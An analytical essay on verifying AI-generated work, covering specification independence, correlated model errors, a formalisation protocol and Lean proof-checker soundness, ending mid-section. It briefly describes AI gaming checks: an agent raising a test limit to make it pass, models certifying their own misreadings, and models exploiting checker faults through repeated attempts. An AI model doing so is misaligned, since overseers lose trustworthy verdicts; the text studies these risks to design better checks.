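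Some counterexamples don't settle whether a translation is wrong. One textbook statement in the study by Zhang and colleagues is that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. The zero matrix has no inverse, but Lean's library defines its inverse as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every formal hypothesis without containing the identity. The formal statement is therefore false. Yet three reviewers graded the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, perhaps because the textbook's wording doesn't explicitly require the matrices to have inverses. Someone has to decide how to read the textbook statement before the counterexample can show whether the translator made a mistake.

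*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that the verifier should check the answer and a person should check the question. This division is right in principle, but the person may find it difficult to check the question. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Timothy Chow points out that an average referee would struggle to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint. Many experts have examined the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but only one person may read the formal statement of a minor lemma.

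Concrete cases are easier for the manager to judge than whether a formula captures the travel policy. The programmer can show the manager a dozen travel claims near the policy's limits, with the checker's verdict on each. The manager's corrections then become permanent examples, which a program can rerun whenever someone edits the specification.

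## Keeping the specification independent of the generator

Suppose the company asks a language model to write a program that approves meal claims, along with tests for it. The model reads "up to €40 a day" as a limit on each claim. Its program approves two €31 dinners on the same day, and its tests expect that result. The program passes every test, but the same misreading produced the program and the tests, so passing is no evidence that the program follows the policy.

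A generator that can choose its own specification can make any output pass, even without misreading the requirement. After producing an output *y*, it could write the specification "the output equals *y*", and a perfect checker would correctly accept *y*. That verdict would carry no information about whether *y* meets the requirement.

### Four kinds of independence

| Question about the specification | How independence can fail |
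|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The model that writes the approval program also writes its tests |
| What had the writer seen? | A second writer reads the finished program and copies its limit per claim |
| Which model and training data did the writer rely on? | Two models in separate sessions both read "a day" as "a claim" |
| Who can change it later? | An agent with orders to fix a failing test raises the limit in the test from 40 to 70 |

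A company can have some of these kinds of independence without the others. If the same model writes the specification and the output in separate sessions, neither session has access to the other's work, but both have the same training. Two different models in one conversation have different training, but one may adopt an interpretation already in the conversation. A specification written by a careful expert gives no protection if the generator can edit the file.

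*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) draws similar distinctions for models that review finished work. A reviewer has *context independence* if it has not seen the conversation that produced the work, and *model independence* if it is a different model. Song also tests reviewers that see only the work, not the original request. A specification writer, by contrast, must see the request but not the output.

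### How often two writers fail together

Let *p*_A(*x*) be the probability that writer A misreads task *x*, and *p*_B(*x*) the same for writer B. Suppose that they work in isolation, so that on any given task neither one's failure affects the other's. Both then fail on that task with probability *p*_A(*x*) *p*_B(*x*). Averaged over all tasks, this gives

P(both fail) = E[*p*_A *p*_B] = E[*p*_A] E[*p*_B] + Cov(*p*_A, *p*_B).

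The covariance is positive if the tasks that are hard for one writer tend to be hard for the other. Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy and each writer fails on 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each writer fails on half of those:

- Each writer fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of tasks.
- Both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of tasks.
- If their failures were independent across tasks, both would fail on only 0.059² = 0.35%.

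The true rate is about seven times the prediction, even though the writers never communicate. Isolation stops one writer from copying the other's mistake, but both can still fail on the same hard tasks. Choosing writers who find different tasks hard reduces these shared failures. If each writer found a different 10% of tasks hard, with no overlap, and failed on 1% of the rest, each would still fail on 5.9% of all tasks, but both would fail on only 0.11%.

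When the program and the specification are both wrong, the checker accepts a faulty output only if the faulty specification allows it. If the program applies the €40 limit to each claim and the specification applies it to each week, the checker will reject many of the program's approvals, and someone will look into it. The two mistakes need not be identical for a faulty output to pass, since a specification that requires almost nothing accepts nearly any output.

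If 60% of the joint failures in the example were compatible, the checker would falsely accept 1.5% of outputs. If one writer did both jobs, it could falsely accept as many as 5.9%. Using a separate writer therefore reduces false acceptances considerably, but much less than it would if the two writers' failures were independent.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In *N-version programming*, several programmers write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on the results. The method is most reliable if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

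Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and it returned 241 true-or-false results in reaching that decision. Once a program had passed 200 random acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on one million further cases and compared its results with those of a reference program.

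Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates that there would be about 127 such cases if the programs failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking the angle at one of them, which can be either 0° or 180°, but covered only one of these cases. Of two programs with this fault, one failed 231 times, including on all 37 cases where the other failed. The common faults that Knight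 and Leveson had analysed all involved students from both universities, so classmates sharing ideas cannot explain them.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the tests, and the critics said that their own experiments had come out differently. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson respond convincingly that the critics had never published a statistical test of independence, and that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, ran such a test on 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion as they had.

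Mark Joseph, one of the former students, also objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if several programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson reply that a system also fails when there is no majority, because it delivers no result. They are right about an aircraft, which needs an answer immediately. A company that checks a language model's output can usually reject it and ask someone instead, so Joseph's distinction between a wrong answer and no answer matters more here, and only compatible mistakes lead to a false acceptance.

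Knight and Leveson conclude that calculations which assume versions fail independently can overstate the reliability of N-version programming, but they do not conclude that the technique is useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify that assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

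Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification and 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, 27 never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

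Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points lie almost on a line, the circle through them is very large. Programs written by different agents and in different languages often failed on the same inputs.

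Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But over half of the single programs' failures came from one program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, because at least two of the three members usually had the same fault, so the vote chose the wrong answer.

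### Correlated errors between language models

Multiple-choice tests directly measure how often two models make compatible mistakes, meaning that both choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

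In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often went against it.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a wrong option can tempt any reader and an answer key can be wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses other models to estimate how attractive each wrong option is, and measures only the agreement beyond that. This correction matters more for deciding whether a different model would help than for predicting false acceptances, because a phrase that misleads every model is as dangerous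 as a flaw in their shared training data.

The problem may grow as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge other systems' work. The errors of their ten main judges had an average correlation of 0.21. That sounds low, but a standard formula for *n* equally correlated judges shows its effect:

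*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Ten judges therefore gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including pairs from different providers.

Evidence is mixed on whether using a different family of models helps. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models from the same company or with the same architecture. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on numerical estimates, found no such difference. The models tended to miss the same items in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. A company that relies on two models should measure how often they fail together on its own tasks, rather than assume that models from different suppliers fail independently.

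### The Formal Context Protocol

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes the Formal Context Protocol, which separates the writers of a specification from the generator. One language model splits a request into individual requirements, quotes the words each one is based on and flags ambiguous phrases. Two *formalisers*, also language models, then translate the requirements into logic. Neither sees the generator's output or the other formaliser's work.

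Ordinary programs then check the output against both readings. They also search for requirements that contradict each other and for a behaviour that one reading allows and the other forbids. If they find such a behaviour, the person who made the request gets a question with a concrete example, such as a function call and its two possible results. To measure false acceptances, Shashank compared the verdicts with a third "gold" reading, which the protocol never used. All the models were versions of Claude.

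One request asked for a checkout function with seven rules. Shipping costs $4.99, but orders of $50 or more ship free. Another rule is that the total must never fall when a customer adds an item. These rules conflict. A $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 cart costs $50.00, so adding one cent of goods lowers the bill by $4.98. Three models wrote the function along with their own tests:

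| Model | Own tests passed | What the code does | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 134 | Charges $4.98 for shipping on a $50.00 cart | Shipping |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 196 | Lets the bill fall from $54.98 to $50.00 | Adding items never lowers the bill |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 745 | Charges 2 cents for shipping on a $49.98 cart | Shipping |

Each model's tests assume that model's own resolution of the conflict. When run on the other models' programs, the tests failed in up to 212 of 745 cases. The protocol found the conflict in 17 to 65 seconds, before any code existed. It produced questions about which rule should give way, whether the $50 applies before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent. If the store decides that free shipping matters more, the protocol approves Sonnet's code on the remaining requirements and rejects the other two programs.

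#### Four hardware designs

Shashank also tested four small hardware designs and faulty versions of them, which together violated requirements in 244 instances. When a solver proved only one formaliser's assertions, it wrongly certified the design in 56 of these instances, or 23%. The formalisers had not seen the designs, so 23% is how often a single reading failed even without copying from the generator. All 98 of the formalisers' translations were well formed, but only 44 matched the gold reading.

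One design was a queue that holds data until another component is ready for it. The request prohibited the producer from adding data to a full queue, and one formaliser treated this rule as an assumption. The solver therefore excluded every case in which a full queue received more data, so a design that mishandled those cases could pass. A vacuity test detected two of the resulting properties, and comparison with the other formaliser's reading revealed the rest.

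Stricter rules for accepting a requirement reduced the false certificates, but they also accepted fewer requirements on the reference designs:

| What the checker requires | Accepted on the reference designs | Violations certified |
|---|---|---|
| One formaliser's assertions hold | 92 of 104 | 56 of 244 |
| Both formalisers' assertions hold | 77 of 104 | 10 of 244 |
| The readings also agree wherever all the other requirements hold, and the design meets those too | 31 of 104 | 0 of 244 |
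| The readings agree in every case | 7 of 104 | 0 of 244 |

All 45 disagreements between formalisers involved a real error. This follows almost from logic alone, because two readings with different meanings cannot both match the gold reading. Agreement does not rule out error, since both formalisers were wrong on two of the 11 requirements on which they agreed.

#### Ten programming tasks and three false certificates

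Nine more programming requests each contained a planted conflict. The three models resolved the conflict the same way in all nine, and in eight their programs behaved identically on every call Shashank tried. In those eight cases, a company that compared the programs with each other would have found no sign of a problem.

Over all ten tasks, the models' programs contained 33 violations, and relying on the models' own tests would have certified every one. The setup made this almost certain, because no program can satisfy contradictory rules and each model kept working until its own tests passed. The figure therefore shows that such tests cannot expose how the model that wrote them interpreted a request, but it does not measure how often ordinary requests lead to violations. In 25 of 30 cases, the model's summary mentioned the conflict, so a reader could have learned of it there.

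The protocol certified three of the 33 violations, all in a task about gift cards. A card could hold at most $500, and a load of $100 or more earned a $5 bonus. The request required an error for any load that would take the card over the cap, but left unclear whether the bonus counts toward the cap. On the literal reading, the program must accept a load of $495.01 onto an empty card, even though the bonus brings the balance to $500.01. Both formalisers and all three models counted the bonus, so their programs refused the load.

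The protocol had flagged the ambiguous phrase and left the cap as an open question. The answer also determines which loads the program must accept, but that requirement had no flag, so the protocol certified it. A solver later proved that the programs met the formalisers' readings for every possible sequence of calls. This made conformance more certain but could not reveal the misreading. The gold reading was only Shashank's choice, and the store might want the bonus to count, which is a reason to ask the store.

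Shashank then added another isolated formaliser and instructed it to adopt the reading that nobody had chosen. Any requirement that changes under this reading now goes to the person who made the request. Across the ten tasks, this removed all three false certificates but also withheld 12 of 87 correct ones. A refined rule withheld only three correct ones. Shashank designed both rules after seeing the failure, so they need testing on new tasks.

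#### An email and a returns assistant

One request was for a launch email with a greeting, three features, each with a benefit, and fewer than seven sentences in the body. Counted literally, these parts need seven sentences. Claude Opus, acting as a judge, passed all 33 items on its checklists for three emails. It had decided not to count the greeting, which is defensible, but did not report that every email fails if the greeting counts.

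Shashank also checked an assistant for store returns by treating the model's proposed actions as completely unknown. Code around the model enforced eight of nine rules whatever the model proposed, and the ninth was part of a planted conflict. In a simpler version without this code, every rule depended on the model complying with it, and the solver found that the model could issue a $406 refund in its first turn. For the rules that the code enforces, the company does not need to know what the model's errors correlate with.

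Shashank concludes that every form of agreement in the study failed at least once, including agreement between code and its tests, between formalisers, and between programs. The evidence supports asking someone when there is a disagreement and treating agreement as weak support. This evidence comes from small tasks, conflicts that Shashank planted, and a single family of models, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

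### Does a second model help?

Song tested whether a different model reviews finished work better than the model that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude itself, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed them in 900 sessions.

One fresh Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7%. The difference may be due to GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than to using two different models. The mixed pair found only 4.1 percentage points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews did, which was not statistically significant.

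The models found partly different errors. Two Claude sessions shared 52% of the errors that either found, while a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session shared 46%. But in the main comparison, both models missed 65 of the 150 errors. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored below Claude's review of its own work when it saw the request, so a different model is not always useful. A fresh session alone made no significant difference, and repeating the review in the same session made the results worse.

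These numbers are rough. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody audited its matches. The main comparison also used some of the better runs. Over all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and the Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. Newer models have replaced all of the reviewers. The study supports using a capable second model where missed errors would have serious consequences, but it does not show that the benefit comes from independence.

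### Anchors outside the model

If a second model checks the first, something must show that the second is right, and adding a third model would raise the same question. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that this chain of checks must end in an *anchor*, a standard whose errors come from a different source than those of the system under test. An anchor can be a measurement, the result of running a program, or an established definition. Yin excludes another language model's answer because it is external but not independent.

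The card statement in the hotel example is an anchor of this kind. A model may misread €140 as €104 on a blurred bill, and a second model may make the same mistake because it reads the same blurred image. The bank's record is not derived from the bill, so it is unlikely to contain that error. The covariance in the formula above should therefore be close to zero.

An anchor supports only the claim it records. Yin distinguishes evidence that someone authorised an action from evidence that a statement is true and evidence that an action took place. A manager's approval shows that the company agreed to pay for a trip, but not that the hotel charged €420.

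An accurate checker does not help if the model decides what to check. In one of Yin's experiments, a model divided 20 mathematics problems into parts and specified what a verifier should test. The verifier had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the system solved only 13 to 16 problems in each of three runs. The same model solved all 20 without the verifier. Yin attributes the loss mainly to how the model divided the problems. Using several proof kernels would not have helped, because they would all have checked the same badly chosen statements.

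Yin's rule seems too strict if it means that a second model provides no evidence, since a second formaliser exposed dozens of errors in Shashank's hardware study. But the rule is right that agreement between models cannot settle what a request means. The person with authority over the travel policy decides what it means. Another employee can only offer another reading, and people can share mistakes too, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

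### Separating the roles, and what it costs

1. Name the person who has authority over the requirement. Only that person can settle what it means.

2. Write the specification from the request before anyone sees an output. If a model writes it, use a fresh session without the generator's code, tests or explanations.

3. Have a second writer do the same in isolation. Choose a capable one, preferably a different model or a person, and measure how often the two fail together on cases with known answers.

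4. List the ambiguous phrases in the request. For each one, have another writer formalise a reading that nobody has chosen, and note every requirement that changes.

5. Compare the readings with a solver. Turn each difference or contradiction into a concrete case and ask the person from step 1. Keep the flagged phrases open even if the writers agree.

6. Store the approved specification where the generator cannot edit it. Record who approves each change and why.

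7. Get the facts for each check from a source that the generator does not control, such as the bank or the booking system.

The extra model calls for Shashank's 20 additional formalisers cost only $25 in total. The larger burden is the number of decisions left for people. On the checkout task, the protocol certified only 9 of 27 combinations of requirement and program before anyone answered the questions it generated, and on another task it certified none. When an automated version reviewed a program that reads durations such as "2h", the models took 12 minutes and the analyses took 31. The report certified five requirements and listed 13 open items. Shashank did not measure how long people need to answer such questions.

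The questions concern the request, so one answer serves every program written for it. The procedure is therefore most worthwhile for a specification that a company will use many times, such as a travel policy. For a short, one-off request, a simpler step may be enough. Shashank tried the protocol on 20 small programming problems and 60 versions of them with deliberate ambiguities, contradictions or omissions. It finished reviewing 53 of the altered versions and asked a question backed by a solver's result about 34 of them. Without the protocol, the same model asked about 56 of the 60 when told only to ask questions before coding.

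## Making the checking program trustworthy

The checking program can still return a wrong verdict even when the manager has settled what the travel policy means and the generator cannot alter the specification. LEDA's matching checker, for example, was only 26 lines long but lacked a necessary test. The developers of proof assistants have worked on this problem longer than most, so their tools show how far a checking program can be trusted.

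### What a proof check relies on

In the proof assistant Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. This theorem says that "p and q" implies "q and p":

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Here `h` is a proof of "p and q", `h.1` proves p, and `h.2` proves q. The kernel works out the type of the expression after `:=` and compares it with the statement. If `h.1` and `h.2` were swapped, the expression would prove "p and q" instead, and the kernel would reject it.

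People rarely write long proofs this way. They call *tactics*, programs that search for a proof and build the expression. Tactics are large and change often, but a bug in one normally costs only a failed proof, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The trusted base contains the parts that nothing else checks:

| Part | What a fault could do |
|---|---|
| Statement | Lean proves a theorem that nobody asked about |
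| Logic | The rules themselves allow a contradiction |
| Axioms | The proof assumes something false, or assumes its own conclusion |
| Kernel | The program accepts a step that the rules forbid |
| Parser | The checker reads a different statement from the one in the file |
| Compiler | The running kernel behaves differently from its source code |
| Operating system and hardware | A stored or calculated value changes |

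A small kernel helps because people can read all of it and other programmers can write their own versions. Those versions need a proof they can read without running Lean. An *export* lists every definition, theorem and proof expression in a plain format, with no tactics or executable code. The program that writes the export needs little trust, because the checker will almost certainly reject a garbled proof, and a garbled proof that is still valid does no harm. The program could mislead someone only by changing the statement or its definitions.

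Some Lean proofs enlarge the trusted base by running a compiled program and accepting its answer as an axiom. This is faster than making the kernel work through a long calculation. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the result depends on the compiler and on every place where a library replaces a definition with faster code. Independent checkers cannot check these proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

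Faults outside the kernel can also mislead a user directly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean's editor marking an absurdly short proof of the theorem as correct. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up strings, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and the next version of Lean fixed it.

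### Honest mistakes and hostile proofs

How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. This is sensible even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, because a model that keeps trying until Lean accepts its proof may come across a trick before it finds a valid argument.

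A Lean file is also a program. Its tactics can perform any action on the computer that compiles it, so a hostile file could tamper with the machine that is supposed to judge it. The reference recommends four checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | The imported libraries and their axioms |
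| List of axioms | No earlier result is unfinished or rests on an extra assumption | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
| lean4checker, which replays stored proofs through the kernel | No program added a theorem behind the kernel's back | The stored files, and the safety of the build |
| comparator | The theorem is the one the user requested, and the build ran in isolation | The user's own statement, the sandbox, the logic and the kernel |

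The list of axioms exposes unfinished proofs because Lean turns each gap into an axiom with a recognisable name. An ordinary mathematical proof should list at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when they are grouped into classes. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. Any other axiom on the list is an assumption that somebody has to justify.

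### Lean's comparator, step by step

Lean's developers built comparator for a series of competitions in which language models submit proofs. Lean's *Comparator* documents the procedure:

1. The user writes a *challenge* file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The user must do this before compiling anything from the model, because a hostile file could have altered the challenge.

2. Comparator compiles the challenge and the model's solution in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment. Code in the sandbox can read the file system, but it can write only to the project's build folder and the system's device folder.

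3. A separate program exports both compiled files, again in a sandbox. Comparator avoids loading Lean's own compiled files because these go straight into its memory, where a malformed file could do damage.

4. Comparator checks that the theorem is the same in both exports, along with every definition that the theorem uses.

5. It lists the axioms behind the solution and rejects any that the user has not permitted.

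6. It replays the whole solution through Lean's official kernel. The user can also request a replay through nanoda, a separately written kernel.

Comparing the definitions matters as much as comparing the theorems. Suppose the challenge defines "largest" correctly and asks for a proof that the largest number in a list is at least as big as every number in it. A solution could copy the theorem word for word but redefine "largest" as the sum of the numbers' absolute values. The theorem would still be true, and any kernel would accept the proof. Comparator rejects the solution because the definitions differ.

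Comparator can guarantee much less when the user wants the model to supply a definition, because the model again chooses part of its own specification. In an example from Lean's documentation, a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true leaves a statement blank and requires a proof that this statement is equivalent to the hypothesis. The user expects "true" or "false", but a solution can fill the blank with the hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The documentation therefore requires another verifier, possibly a person, to look at every such answer.

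Comparator's guarantee also depends on the sandbox, operating system and hardware working correctly, and on the user running it without administrator rights. If Comparator uses two kernels, at least one must be correct, since a false proof would have to pass both; if it uses only one, that kernel must be correct.

### The kernel faults of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

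In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the forum Tildes, skybrian quotes at length from the Lean developers' postmortem of the case. The official kernel had left out a check on *inductive types*, which define data by listing the ways to build it. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by a list. For certain nested definitions, the kernel never checked some of the arguments. The part of Lean that processes ordinary code does check them, so only a program that bypassed that part could trigger the bug.

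Nanoda performed the check that the official kernel lacked, but it omitted a different one, on expressions that extract a component from a structure. The false proof exploited both omissions. Jeremy Chen had independently reported nanoda's fault, which had been fixed a week before the report about Lean's kernel arrived. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

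Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Within an hour, the developers wrote a fix that makes the kernel check the missing arguments. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* confirms that the fault also affected comparator, and advises anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had ported the kernel's treatment of inductive types without adding the missing check. A second checker gives little protection in the parts that its developers copied from the first.

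This was one of several faults that summer. Six days earlier, the developers had fixed another, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, exploiting it required running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, so comparator blocked it. *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists both repairs among fixes for five definite soundness faults. Two of the five could let a false proof past comparator if it used only the official kernel. AI-driven testing then exposed three more soundness faults. *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* lists their repairs and extra defensive checks.

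Other proof assistants have similar problems. Researchers found seven faults in Rocq with Claude's help, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, acknowledges that people have found soundness faults in Isabelle and many other systems. Stronger models have made such faults easier to find, both for people who want to repair them and for people who want to exploit them. The faults were already there, so a run of discoveries doesn't mean that these programs have become less reliable.

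The blog post's title suggests a possible remedy, putting less in the kernel. In Isabelle and other descendants of LCF, code outside the kernel constructs inductive types from simpler definitions, and the kernel checks the construction. If that outer code omits a check, the construction should fail rather than produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, so it is larger, and an independent developer has more rules to implement correctly.

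### Do several kernels help?

The usual argument for using several kernels is that programmers working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* applies this argument to versions of Lean's kernel written in different programming languages. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that shared mistakes are so unlikely. The Collatz case raises a different objection, because one proof passed both kernels even though their faults were different.

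Whether an author is careless or determined makes a large difference. Suppose that each kernel independently has a 20% chance of containing an undiscovered fault. Suppose also that an honest but mistaken proof has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering any given fault. A determined searcher, by contrast, finds every fault that exists and can combine them in one proof. The chance that a false proof passes is then:

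| | Honest mistake | Determined search |
|---|---|---|
| One kernel | 1 in 5 million | 20% |
| Two kernels | 4 in 100 trillion | 4% |
| Three kernels | smaller still | 0.8% |

These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. An honest mistake is accepted only if it happens to hit a fault in every kernel, so extra kernels make this very unlikely. Someone searching for faults needs only that they exist, so the protection extra kernels give against a search depends on how many faults remain in each one.

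If a language model can submit thousands of attempts to the checker and receives a verdict on each, it is searching for anything the checker accepts. That includes invalid outputs that pass because of a fault in the checker, so the model can find such faults even if nobody told it to cheat.

The postmortem still defends independent kernels, on the grounds that the false proof needed two distinct faults and that users with current versions of both programs were safe. This seems right. The attack worked only with an outdated version of nanoda, whose fault the developers had already fixed, so requiring a second kernel did make the attack harder. But users cannot know in advance whether the current versions contain another such pair of faults.

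### Checkers that come with a proof

A different approach is to prove that the checker itself is sound. Roughly, the proof must show that for every possible file, if the checker accepts the file, then the theorems in it are true. Such a proof covers faults that nobody has thought of, so a longer search or a cleverer combination does not help against the part of the program it covers. Writing the proof can also reveal missing tests, as it did with LEDA's matching checker.

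The soundness proof also needs checking, usually with a proof assistant. That proof is fixed before any untrusted output arrives, so using one checker to justify another is less circular than it looks. Experts can study the proof for months and run it through several kernels, and a model that later submits a false theorem cannot change it.

A proof that a checker for Lean's whole logic never accepts a false theorem would also prove that the logic is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system capable of basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a soundness proof must either assume something that Lean's logic cannot prove or cover only part of that logic. The extra assumption may come from set theory, which mathematicians have examined for a century. The user then relies on familiar mathematics instead of thousands of lines of code.

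The proof also covers only the program it describes. In *log who watches the watchers* on kirancodes.me, Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. The most serious fault was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and another was in a file parser that no theorem covered. A verified checker similarly needs code to read the file, manage memory and print the verdict, and its soundness theorem may not cover that code.

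Verified checkers work best alongside several separate kernels written in different languages. A soundness proof protects against a search for logical faults, and the separate kernels are unlikely to share a fault in their compilers or memory management.

### Checking 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He estimated that the argument would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language (Xataka, *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*), so nobody could referee it in the usual way.

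Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof described as verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them: is the statement right, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a fault in Lean?

#### The statement

Alpöge did not write the statement. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project behind it. The definition concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes and returns complex numbers. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number *s*,

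if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The excluded negative numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have understood since the nineteenth century. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The condition *s* ≠ 1 ensures that this arbitrary value cannot affect the hypothesis.

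Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This applies the test of known consequences to the most heavily examined statement in Mathlib.

#### The build

The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules, which Alpöge distributed as 14 compressed archives. Sutherland compiled every module without an error. Dozens of other people built the proof, and Xataka reports that they all obtained an export of 61,570,595,788 bytes. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection matched the export byte for byte.

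These matches are strong evidence that nobody was checking a damaged or altered copy, and that the result did not depend on one person's computer. But a false proof would produce identical files just as reliably, so the checkers had to examine the contents to determine whether the argument was valid.

#### The match and the axioms

Comparator confirmed that the proof established Mathlib's statement. A comparison tool in con-leche, another checker, confirmed the same for all five main theorems, which include generalised versions of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. The five theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume the hypothesis or any unproved result.

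A later project shows why the axiom list matters. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider class of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check the next day found three declared external axioms in the extension, each meant to represent a published theorem. The kernel can confirm that the conclusion follows from these axioms, but not that they match the published theorems, so somebody has to compare the two.

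The same kind of mismatch can arise between a formal proof and the accompanying prose. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations differed from the argument in its paper, though Hansen thought the Lean code did solve the problem. Alpöge's release avoided this because the Lean code was the proof and no paper claimed to restate it.

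#### The kernels

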